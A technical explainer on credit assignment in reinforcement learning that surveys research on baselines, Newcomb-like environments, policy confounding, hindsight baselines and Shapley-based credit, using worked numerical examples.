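A critic that has the same information as the policy can still produce wrong advantages. Suppose an agent without memory picks up one of two keys, walks down a corridor, and reaches a door that only one of the keys opens. Opening the door gives a reward of 10. The corridor looks the same with either key. If the agent picks each key half the time, the critic predicts a return of 5 in the corridor, and one-step bootstrapping gives both keys an advantage of 0 instead of +5 and −5.

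*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) shows that when an agent relies on an incomplete summary of its past, bootstrapping generally converges to something other than the true Q. This error disappears if the critic also receives the environment's state, which here includes the key. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient also stays unbiased if the critic receives the full history and only part of the state.

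### Newcomb's problem

In the examples so far, an agent that wants a high return needs the interventional contrast. Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is harder. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box. The agent's policy one-boxes with probability p.

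Suppose first that the predictor foresees the action the agent will draw, perhaps because it knows the agent's random seed. Then every episode of one-boxing returns 1,000,000 and every episode of two-boxing returns 1,000, so the conditional difference is +999,000. But the predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, so if an experimenter overrode the draw at the last moment, taking one box instead of two would lose 1,000. The random draw is a common cause of the action and the contents of the boxes. The causal argument for the advantage doesn't apply here because it requires the draw to be independent of everything else that affects the return.

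If the predictor can read only the policy's probabilities and fills the opaque box with probability p, the sampled action is again independent of the box's contents. Two-boxing earns 1,000 more than one-boxing at any given p, and the conditional and interventional differences are both −1,000.

| | Predictor foresees the draw | Predictor reads p |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional difference, one-boxing minus two-boxing | +999,000 | −1,000 |
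| Interventional difference | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Difference that sampled gradients follow | +999,000 | −1,000 |
| Change in expected return as p goes from 0 to 1 | +999,000 | +999,000 |

In both versions, the expected return is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is 500,500 for an agent that starts at p = 0.5. If the agent follows sampled gradients, it learns to one-box with the first predictor, and its return rises to 1,000,000. With the second predictor, it learns to two-box, and its return falls to 1,000.

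The difference comes from a term that the policy gradient theorem leaves out, because its proof assumes that the reward for a given action doesn't depend on θ. In a one-step problem without that assumption, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σₐ ∇π(a) Q(a) + Σₐ π(a) ∇Q(a)

REINFORCE estimates only the first sum. With the second predictor, Q is 1,000,000p for one-boxing and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for two-boxing. The first sum is then −1,000 ∇p, and the sum that REINFORCE omits is +1,000,000 ∇p.

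Subtracting V does not change either outcome. At p = 0.5, the advantages are +499,500 for one-boxing and −499,500 for two-boxing with the first predictor, and −500 and +500 with the second.

With the first predictor, subtracting the contents of the opaque box as a baseline would leave 0 after one-boxing and 1,000 after two-boxing, so the agent would learn to two-box. The proof that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged does not cover this baseline, because the contents carry information about the draw. Subtracting them would isolate the causal effect of the action, but the agent would earn $999,000 less per episode.

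The behaviour with the first predictor matches a result in Oesterheld (2018), *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. An agent that repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems acts as evidential decision theory recommends, and REINFORCE learns in much the same way. With the second predictor, evidential and causal decision theory agree once the agent knows p, because the action then gives no further evidence about the box.

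### Environments that respond to the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study problems of the second kind, where rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. They consider agents that learn action values and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. They prove that if the learned values become accurate and the policy converges, it can converge only to a policy whose every action is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads p, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but the calculation above leads to the same policy.

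An agent that ignores the environment's response can still learn the best policy. In Death in Damascus, another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between two cities and survives, for a reward of 10, only if Death has gone to the other one. Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. If q is the agent's probability of staying in Damascus, staying is worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 10q. Sampled gradients average to the difference, 10(1 − 2q), which is half the true derivative of the expected return with respect to q, 20(1 − 2q). They still lead a policy-gradient agent to the best policy, which is to choose each city with equal probability.

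Bell and colleagues expect such responses to be common when AI systems interact with people. Their main example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which, careful driving might do much better. But once many careful cars are on the road and drivers know how they behave, some people cut them off. Comparing actions under a fixed policy leaves out this effect.

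Other researchers study the same problem under the name performative learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a stable policy, which is optimal in the environment it produces, from the one that earns the highest return after the environment responds. Two-boxing is stable in this sense, but it earns less than one-boxing. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the part of the gradient that comes from people changing their behaviour in response to the policy.

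A recent experiment with a language model shows the effect of the missing term. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on stories in which it plays a one-shot game against a copy of itself. In the standard version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The training algorithm sampled 16 responses to each prompt, graded each on its average result against the others, and subtracted the group's average grade from each grade.

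If the model cooperates with probability p, the expected grade is 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2p for defecting. Cooperating is always worse by 1, so training favours defection. But the average grade is p, so it falls as the model learns to defect.

A reader of the post asked why the algorithm subtracted the group average, since this makes a group where everyone cooperates look the same as one where everyone defects. The subtraction does hide that difference, but raw grades would push the model towards defection just as strongly on average, with more noise.

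The training also affected the model's stated opinions. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 switched from the evidential view to the causal one and 2 switched the other way. According to the post, the set-up was deliberately simple, and companies are unlikely to train their models on anything so close to this game.

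To learn the effect of p itself, an agent has to compare policies. In Newcomb's problem with either predictor, the average return is 400,600 for a policy with p = 0.4 and 600,400 for one with p = 0.6. Bell and colleagues mention methods that predict a whole policy's expected return as a possible way around the problem, but are unsure how practical these are.

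## Do baselines steer agents away from spurious cues?

A policy can create a misleading correlation even in an environment with no hidden variables. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. One of their examples, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key and has to bring it to the door. Once it has learned to fetch the key every time, it always has the key when it gets near the door, so its neural network can rely on location and ignore whether the agent has the key. This works as long as episodes start near the key, but when one starts near the door, the agent tries the door without the key.

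Their definition applies the do-operator to what the agent sees instead of what it does. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that a network uses. The policy confounds Φ if rewards or transitions depend on whether the agent reached Φ(s) by its own choices or an experimenter set Φ(s). For example, an agent that walked to the door has the key, but an agent that someone placed there may not. The confounding in the previous section distorted Q. Here Q(s,a) can be exactly right for the full state, and the problem is which features the network learns to use.

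*Bad Habits* introduced two other gridworlds. In Frozen T-Maze, a signal at the start shows which of two goals is correct. If the agent always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can infer the signal from its location and doesn't need to remember it. In Diversion, the usual route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the part of its observation that shows the row.

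Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in all three and tested them in versions that forced them off their usual route. Test performance rose, then fell as the agents settled on one route. DQN, an off-policy method that learns action values from a store of past experience, kept its performance, though in Frozen T-Maze it needed a store of 100,000 steps rather than 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in Frozen T-Maze, but not in Key2Door. A large store and random actions both give the network a wider range of situations to learn from.

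### A value function that ignores the key

Suau's *Breaking Habits* makes the most direct experimental case that subtracting a baseline does causal work. It supposes that the value function sees only Φ(s), while the action values still depend on the full state because they come from observed returns. The advantage is then Q(s,a) − V(Φ(s)), and Suau proves that it equals

(1 − P(s,a|Φ(s))) (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

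Here P(s,a|Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs whose states give the value function the same input, Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs in that group. If Φ(s) contains the full state, the expression reduces to the earlier identity with the factor 1 − π(a|s).

*Breaking Habits* calculates these quantities for the cell next to the door, where the value function's only input is the location. Under a random policy, the agent has the key on 83.2% of its visits to this cell.

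| Situation and action | Share of cases | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, right | 41.6% | 1 | 0.305 |
| Key, left | 41.6% | 0.662 | −0.033 |
| No key, right | 8.4% | 0 | −0.695 |
| No key, left | 8.4% | 0.038 | −0.657 |

If the policy now chooses the better action 90% of the time, the agent almost always has the key here, and most of its data come from going right with it. The advantage of going right with the key falls to 0.006, while its Q stays at 1. Going right without the key now has an advantage of −0.994, although its Q is still 0. Suau argues that weighting by these advantages counteracts the imbalance in the data, making the network less likely to drop the key from its features.

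The factor in front is never more than 1, so the formula shrinks common pairs rather than amplifying rare ones. A rare pair also needs an unusual value to get much weight. For example, going left with the key is rare under the improved policy too, but its advantage is only −0.044.

### The experiments

Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE agents in the same three gridworlds, on either advantages or Q-values with no baseline subtracted, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. With both algorithms, the agents trained on advantages did well in the original and altered environments, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones.

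To see which features the policies used, Suau measured how much their action probabilities changed when one feature changed. In Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal after 100,000 steps, except at the start. In Diversion, they stopped using the row after 10,000 steps. The agents trained on advantages kept using both cues.

Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze. A larger batch is more likely to include a few visits to unusual states, but only if the agent still visits them.

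Suau notes that the environments were designed to expose policy confounding, and *Breaking Habits* draws no conclusions about more complex ones. The theorem would not hold as stated if the agent learned Q entirely with a network that used the same limited features. Training on advantages also does not guarantee that an agent will learn the causal features.

### A contrast between states

The word "advantage" covers two comparisons here:

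Q(s,a) − V(Φ(s)) = [ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] + [ V(s) − V(Φ(s)) ]

The first bracket compares an action with the policy's average in the same state, which is the interventional contrast from earlier sections. The second compares the state with others that the value function does not distinguish from it. We can calculate both from Suau's table. The results below are for an agent that is at the door without the key and should go left to fetch it.

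| Chance of choosing the better action | Advantage of right | Action part | Advantage of left | Action part | State part, same for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.695 | −0.019 | −0.657 | +0.019 | −0.676 |
| 70% | −0.960 | −0.353 | −0.456 | +0.151 | −0.607 |
| 90% | −0.994 | −0.683 | −0.235 | +0.076 | −0.311 |

Under the random policy, about 97% of the −0.695 comes from the state part, so it mostly reflects how bad it is to be at the door without the key rather than the effect of going right. The same penalty applies to going left, so the better action has a negative "advantage" in every row. The action part grows as the policy improves and makes up most of the −0.994 in the last row, but by then the agent is almost never in this state.

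The state part is the same for both actions, so it adds nothing to the expected gradient. A critic that used the key would remove it. In terms of variance reduction, then, most of the signal that *Breaking Habits* relies on under the random policy is noise left by a poor baseline.

The exact gradient can itself teach the bad habit. Suppose the policy's logit for going right in this cell is a location weight, plus a key weight if the agent has the key. Under the random policy, the expected update to the location weight, per visit to the cell, is

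0.25 × (0.832 × 0.338 − 0.168 × 0.038) ≈ 0.07

where 0.338 and 0.038 are the gaps between the two actions' values with and without the key. The update is positive, so going right becomes more likely without the key as well. It is the same with any baseline that doesn't depend on the action.

The experimental effect must therefore come from finite samples and how they affect later training, which could happen in at least two ways. First, going right without the key returns 0 in Suau's table, so an agent trained on Q-values learns nothing directly from that mistake, whereas subtracting almost any positive number from the return would make the agent less likely to go right. Second, an agent trained on Q-values keeps reinforcing whatever it just did (a committal update), which narrows its behaviour and therefore its data.

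Suau's results for Frozen T-Maze fit the second explanation. The agents trained on Q-values ended up taking one fixed path for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several. When an agent varies its path, its location predicts the signal less well, so the spurious correlation is weaker. The baseline might therefore work much like the random actions in *Bad Habits*, by keeping the data varied.

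A constant baseline of, say, 0.7 would be a useful control, because if it protected the agents just as well, little of the benefit would come from V. Forcing the critic to use the key would test the theorem more directly, because it would remove the contrast between states. The reported experiments only compare learned advantages against no baseline subtraction, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

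### Why normalising removes the benefit

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* already used advantages, and they still developed the habits. Suau attributes this to normalisation, in which most PPO implementations subtract the mean of each batch's advantages and divide by their standard deviation. In Key2Door, turning normalisation on did remove the benefit. Many PPO agents train with it on, which limits where the finding applies in practice.

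*SeeUPO* (2026) points out that batch normalisation applies the same constants to every sample, and that dividing by a common number leaves the samples' relative sizes unchanged. So the claim in *Breaking Habits* that normalisation removes the scaling effect of the advantage can't be quite right within a batch.

Normalisation changes the scale of the advantages from one batch to the next. Suppose a batch contains only visits to the cell by the door with the key, under the policy that chooses the better action 90% of the time. The advantages are 0.006 for going right and −0.044 for going left, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Normalising turns them into about 0.33 and −3. A batch from which the network has almost nothing left to learn then changes it about as much as one that contains a rare mistake, and many such batches could overwrite what it had learned about the key. *Deep Reinforcement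 Learning* (2026) warns of another problem with small batches, which is that their means and standard deviations are noisy. Suau's PPO agents used batches of 32.

Work on language models supports this account. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. As the model approached a perfect score, normalisation kept enlarging the small advantages that remained. Without normalisation, the model did about as well in training and better on AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. On a set of about 40,000 problems, removing normalisation helped only modestly, probably because training had not converged. Qi and colleagues were studying why training with a critic is often unstable, and they did not test which features the model relied on.

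### Evidence from larger environments

Such habits also appear outside gridworlds. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), drone-racing policies trained on a single track effectively memorised one trajectory, and adding a gate along that trajectory caused a crash. But nobody seems to have repeated Suau's comparison between advantages and Q-values at this scale, and the most closely related evidence is mixed.

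In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) studied Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Two levels of the game Ninja can start with equivalent scenes that call for the same action but have different values because one level is longer. A network that predicts values may therefore memorise the background to tell the levels apart, and a policy that shares the network inherits those features.

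Raileanu and Fergus gave the value function its own network and trained the policy network to predict advantages as a side task. After training on 200 levels of each game, their agents scored 62% higher than PPO on the full range of levels. On the four games where they tried it, predicting values instead gave worse results on new levels. Both versions used advantages in their policy updates, so this comparison tests what the network should predict and doesn't show whether subtracting a baseline helps. Raileanu and Fergus also say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why their approach works.

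In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) later added advantage prediction to three algorithms and saw no noticeable effect on performance. They also found that a critic with its own network still influences which data the agent collects, steering it towards observations that carry information about values. This generally made performance worse. The critic's estimates also replaced some of the later rewards in these agents, so the influence may not come from baseline subtraction alone. Still, the result suggests that a learned baseline can steer an agent towards unhelpful data as well as away from it.

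When a language model is trained with GRPO, the baseline compares only responses to the same prompt, so it provides no contrast between states with and without a cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that could search the web or run code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were maths, and every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling a web index entry. The model still learned to respond to the tag. On grade-school maths problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it.

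This could happen even if the advantages were accurate. Searching helps with factual questions, so an accurate contrast between searching and not searching would reinforce it there. But because the question and the tag always appeared together, the contrast doesn't determine which of them the network associates with searching. Yang and colleagues used one seed per run and had no version without a baseline, so the subtraction may still have weakened or strengthened the habit. The effect largely vanished when no more than 70% of the tagged training questions were factual.

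A group baseline also can't distinguish between different ways of earning the same reward. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a correct guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning, which can teach a model to guess. Yang and colleagues dealt with their version of the problem by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, and the tag's effect on searching fell to almost zero.

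## Separating an action's effect from luck: counterfactual and hindsight baselines

Subtracting V from one episode's return leaves that episode's luck in the result, and the luck averages out only over many episodes. The methods below try to remove it from each episode.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* treats chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. After the agent takes action a in state s, nature picks the next state s′. If the reward r depends only on s and a, the agent's contribution is its usual advantage:

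A(s,a) = r + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − V(s)

Nature's contribution is the difference between the value of the actual next state and the value one could expect after that action:

N(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

In the sum A + γN the expectation cancels, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s). If we add up these terms over an episode with the usual discounts, neighbouring values cancel, as they did in the derivation of Kakade and Langford's formula. The result is an exact split of the return:

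G₀ = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ N(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

*Skill or Luck?* illustrates the idea with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. If every ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the starting value is $1 for both people, and every choice of numbers has an advantage of zero. The winner's million is then $1 of starting value, no skill and $999,999 of luck. The loser's return of zero is $1 of starting value minus $1 of bad luck.

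In a longer episode, skill and luck alternate. Suppose the hockey player who shoots half the time makes a pass, the team keeps the puck, and the player then shoots and scores. The result of the shot counts as luck.

| Event | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1/3 |
| The player passes | −1/6 |
| The team keeps the puck | +1/6 |
| The player shoots | +1/6 |
| The shot scores | +1/2 |
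| Return | 1 |

An ordinary update gives the pass a weight of G − V = 2/3, so the player becomes more likely to pass, even though passing has a negative advantage. The 2/3 includes two pieces of good luck and a later good decision. The contributions of luck also depend on the policy, since keeping the puck is worth 1/6 to this player but 1/4 to a player who always shoots.

The split holds in every episode, whichever policy chose the actions. An agent can therefore use least squares to learn V, A and N for its current policy from another policy's data, without importance ratios. As in direct advantage estimation, A must average to zero under the current policy. N must also average to zero over the possible next states, and enforcing this requires a learned model of the environment's transitions.

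*Skill or Luck?* reports tests on five simplified Atari games with 20 random seeds. In the deterministic games, agents did equally well with and without the luck terms, as expected, because N is always zero there. In the games with random events, agents that corrected for both skill and luck did best, followed by those that corrected only for skill, then those that corrected for neither.

### Baselines that use later events

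Another approach keeps the ordinary policy gradient but includes luck in the baseline. If the earlier coin toss for a bonus of 0 or 50 happens after the agent's choice, and the agent knows that the toss is independent of its action, it can subtract the bonus after seeing the result. At p = 0.5, V is now 126, and the four possible episodes are as follows.

| Episode | Return | Return − V | Return − (101 + bonus) |
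|---|---|---|---|
| Right, bonus | 152 | 26 | 1 |
| Right, no bonus | 102 | −24 | 1 |
| Left, bonus | 150 | 24 | −1 |
| Left, no bonus | 100 | −26 | −1 |

Both baselines give an average update of 0.5. The variance of the updates is about 156 with V as the baseline and zero when the baseline includes the bonus.

A baseline may use any information Φ that is independent of the action given the state, even if Φ includes events after the action. Knowing Φ then does not change the action probabilities π(a|s), so the score still averages to zero and the baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate.

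*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) builds a family of algorithms on this rule and explains it with a football match. Alice joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions more likely. Subtracting V doesn't help much, because Alice couldn't know Megan's ability in advance and had to expect an even match. After the game she knows Megan's ability, which her own play didn't influence. A baseline that takes this ability into account is close to 1, so the update is close to zero.

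Mesnard and colleagues prove that the baseline V(s,Φ) = E[G | s, Φ] leaves the expected gradient unchanged if Φ is independent of the action given the state. They also prove that

E[ (G − V(s,Φ))² ] ≤ E[ (G − V(s))² ]

The inequality holds because V(s,Φ) is the best prediction of the return from s and Φ, and a best prediction can't get worse when it has more information. (The last step of the printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

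If Φ depends on the action, multiplying the baseline by π(a|s)/P(a|s,Φ) restores the correct average, as long as Φ never rules out an action that the policy might take. The denominator is the probability of the action once Φ is known. The ratio adds variance of its own, however, so the result can be noisier than subtracting V.

### Learning which events were luck

Sometimes a designer knows which events the agent can't influence. Mesnard and colleagues give examples from earlier work, including a StarCraft II agent whose baseline used the opponent's private observations. Their own method, counterfactual credit assignment, is designed to find such information automatically.

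One neural network processes the whole episode and produces a summary Φ for each step. A second predicts the return from the state and Φ, and the summary network learns to make this prediction accurate. A third predicts the action from the state and Φ. Training penalises the summary network if the predicted action probabilities differ from the policy's, because a difference means that Φ contains information about the action.

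They tested this on a version of a gridworld called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no reward, and then collects ten apples in the next. In the last room it earns 1 for opening a door, but only if it has the key. In the hard version, the apples in an episode are all worth 1 or all worth 10, at random. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key has an expected return of 55. The table shows the weight that an update would give to the agent's decision about the key.

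| Decision | Baseline | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key and open the door | V | 46 | −44 |
| Leave the key | V | 45 | −45 |
| Take the key and open the door | Includes the apples' worth | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the key | Includes the apples' worth | 0 | 0 |

With V as the baseline, the key's effect of 1 is obscured by a swing of 90. A standard agent needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the agents with hindsight baselines learned the task quickly and consistently. In one analysis, the summary network attended most to the steps just after the agent picked up an apple and very little to the step where it opened the door. This is the right pattern because the apples' value is luck, while opening the door is a result of taking the key. When apples were always worth 1, the standard agent also solved the task perfectly.

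A harder test mixed up to six small tasks in one episode, with delayed rewards that ranged from 2 to 100. For a decision that affects only the reward of 2, the rewards from the other tasks are noise. The hindsight agents learned all the tasks within 500 million steps. After two billion steps, the standard agent had reliably learned only the two tasks with rewards of 80 and 100.

### When the extra information reveals the action

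The method fails if Φ contains information about the action. If Φ is the action itself, the baseline equals Q and the agent learns nothing.

A partial leak weakens the update. In the original running example with p = 0.5, if Φ matches the action 90% of the time, the baseline is 101.8 when Φ indicates right and 100.2 when it indicates left. The expected update falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

A leak can reverse the update. Suppose a coin toss after the choice adds 4 to the return on heads, and Φ counts how many of two events occurred: the agent going right and the coin landing heads. If the count is 0 or 2, it reveals the action and the update is zero. If it is 1, the agent either went right and got tails, for a return of 102, or went left and got heads, for a return of 104. The baseline is 103, so going right gets an advantage of −1 and going left gets +1. The expected update is −0.25, so the agent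 learns to go left. This happens because the coin and the action, though independent, become correlated once we know the count.

In a bandit experiment by Mesnard and colleagues, the agent observes a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Its reward falls as the squared error grows and also includes random noise. Afterwards, the agent receives a list of numbers that mixes the correct answer, its own choice and the noise. As the noise grew, the performance of a standard policy-gradient agent fell sharply, while the hindsight agent was mostly unaffected.

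With almost no noise, however, the hindsight agent did worse than at higher noise levels. Its summary was not perfectly independent of its choice, so the agent attributed to chance part of a reward that its choice had determined. Performance fell sharply when Mesnard and colleagues weakened the penalty that enforces this independence. They compare the extreme case, where the agent attributes the whole outcome to chance, to learned helplessness.

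### One episode under another action

So far Φ has been a way to predict returns, but Mesnard and colleagues also connect it to counterfactuals. We again write the return as g(s,a,W), where W is everything else that affects it. To compute a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, we infer W from what happened, change the action, and then use g to compute the new return.

An agent usually doesn't know g. But Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the causal structure, rather than a numerical coincidence, makes Φ independent of the action given the state, then the counterfactual return of another action a, given s and Φ, equals E[G | s, Φ, a]. The agent can learn this expectation from ordinary episodes.

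The theorem uses only the part of the episode contained in Φ. Given the full episode, including its outcome, the data may not determine the counterfactual. The paper illustrates this with a drug and three equally common genetic types, A, B and C. In one model, type A always recovers, type B recovers only with the drug, and type C never recovers. In another, types A and B recover only with the drug, and type C recovers only without it. Both models predict that two thirds of patients recover with the drug and one third without it.

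Under the first model, a patient who received the drug and recovered is equally likely to be type A or B and would have had a 50% chance of recovering without it. Under the second, the same patient would certainly not have recovered without the drug. The estimated effect for this patient is therefore 1/2 or 1, depending on the model, and no trial can show which model is right.

Mesnard and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for training, because both models give the same average effect and so lead to the same policy. They would choose the first model even if its counterfactuals for individual patients were wrong, because its estimates vary less. This is a sensible choice for an agent that only needs a good policy.

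### When removing luck also removes variance

Suppose the agent could observe all of W after each episode. Its best prediction of the return would average over its own possible actions while keeping W fixed, and the update would use the difference

g(s,a,W) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) g(s,a′,W)

This counterfactual contrast compares what happened with what would have happened on average if the agent had redrawn its action and everything else had stayed the same. W is independent of the action given the state, so using it in the baseline also leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

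If luck only adds to the return, as the coin-toss bonus does, it cancels in this difference, leaving exactly A(s,a). The same subtraction, made on a single sample, then removes what the action did not cause and reduces the variance. In the decomposition by Tucker and colleagues, a hindsight baseline can also remove the part of the variance that comes from later chance, which a baseline that depends only on the state, such as V, leaves unchanged.

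Reducing variance and isolating an action's effect become different aims if luck changes that effect. Suppose an agent goes right 90% of the time, and a coin toss after each choice decides whether left or right is better.

| Coin | Return after right | Return after left | Best prediction given the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 109 | 99 | 108 |
| Tails | 91 | 101 | 92 |

Both directions are worth 100 on average, so V is 100 and the true gradient is zero. Including the coin in the baseline reduces the mean squared difference between return and baseline from 73 to 9, as the theorem guarantees, but raises the variance of the updates from 0.81 to 6.57. With V, every update is 0.9 or −0.9, whereas including the coin produces updates of 8.1 or −8.1 in the rare episodes when the agent goes left. The theorem is about how well the baseline predicts the return, and as with V and b*, the best predictor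 isn't always the baseline with the lowest gradient variance.

The lottery shows the same conflict over credit. Given the numbers drawn, the winner's choice had an enormous effect, since it made the difference between a million dollars and nothing. But *Skill or Luck?* counts the win as luck, because the choice has an advantage of zero. Zero is the useful value for learning, since picking the same numbers again won't help.

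### Critics that receive the answer

A baseline for training a language model can easily be given extra information, because the training system often has the correct answer to each problem. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives this answer to the critic but not to the model being trained, and calls the result a privileged value function.

Their condition applies the independence rule to each token. The critic may use extra information only if it is independent of the current token, given the prompt and the text so far. A reference answer qualifies, and so do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, because the model samples those responses separately. The current response's later tokens, its reward and any feedback on it do not qualify. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this restriction is a disadvantage compared with self-distillation, which trains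 a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra information, which can include feedback on the finished response. Unlike self-distillation, though, a valid baseline leaves the training objective unchanged.

One study trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of tasks and compared a privileged critic, an ordinary critic and the group mean. It used both critics only as baselines, subtracting their predictions from full returns.

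| Task | Responses per prompt | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic against group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 1 | Correct answer | Not compared |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 8 | Correct answer | Better |
| Predicting a program's input or output | 4 | The three other responses and their rewards | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Worse |

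The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in all four settings and predicted rewards better than the ordinary critic in each. The improvements in prediction and reward were both largest for Sudoku and smallest for the puzzles with eight responses. An ordinary critic has to partly solve a Sudoku to judge whether a partly filled grid is on the right track, while the privileged critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

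The two critics used the same computing resources, so the comparison between them is fair. The group-mean runs used two fewer eight-GPU machines per run, so they had less computing power. Each setting had only two or three random seeds. (Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixture of the group and critic baselines, which a later section covers.)

These results say less about luck than the football example might suggest. Megan's ability was information that Alice did not have. By contrast, the solution of a Sudoku follows from the starting grid, and other responses to a prompt reveal nothing about how the current one will continue. A perfect critic would therefore make the same prediction with or without the extra information:

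E[ R | text so far, extra information ] = E[ R | text so far ]

where R is the reward. Venkatraman and colleagues do note that information can help even when the critic could have worked it out. In these tasks that is probably the whole explanation, so the experiments show the benefit of a more accurate V.

They also state that the extra information affects learning only by lowering variance. Their results don't quite establish this. Training used slightly outdated data and ignored tokens whose probability had changed a lot, so the baseline could also affect the expected update. Chung and colleagues also found that baselines with equal variance can still lead to different policies.

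### Dividing credit among the actions of an episode

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) want a measure of credit that is causal in Pearl's strict sense. They agree that the advantage correctly gives zero to an action that has no effect, but object that it can't describe what would have happened in a particular episode, or what an action makes possible if the agent chooses differently later.

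Li and colleagues illustrate this with a task that starts with a choice between two branches. On the "skill" branch, the agent's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides the reward and the last action has no effect. If the agent acts at random, both branches have an expected reward of 0.5, so choosing the skill branch has an advantage of zero. But the agent can secure the reward only on the skill branch, and they think choosing that branch deserves credit in an episode where the agent does so.

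The method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, and treats the actions of one episode as the players. It replays the episode with some actions redrawn from a reference policy and records how much the return changes. An action's credit is the average change in return from redrawing that action, taken over all possible orders of redrawing the actions.

In one episode of a version with only two actions, the agent chose the skill branch, acted correctly at the end and earned 1. The reference policy acts at random.

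| Actions redrawn | Average return | Loss compared with the episode |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Redrawing the first action lowers the expected return by 0.25 if it happens before redrawing the last, and by nothing if it happens afterwards, so the first action's credit is the average, 0.125. The last action's credit is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.375. Their advantages are 0 and 0.5. The credits and the advantages both add up to 0.5, but the Shapley rule assigns part of that total to the first action, which made success possible. On the luck branch, both credits average to zero.

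Li and colleagues state that replacing rewards with these credits leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Their proof works if every score in the episode multiplies the total credit, which is the return minus the return of an episode with all actions redrawn. The redrawn return is a valid baseline because it is independent of the original actions. The proof doesn't cover an update that gives each action only its own credit. On the skill branch of the two-action example, the last action would then get an expected update of 0.19 instead of 0.25, because some of its effect is credited to the first action. Their training algorithm adds a weighted sum of later credits to each action's own, but the last action has no later credits, so this doesn't correct its update.

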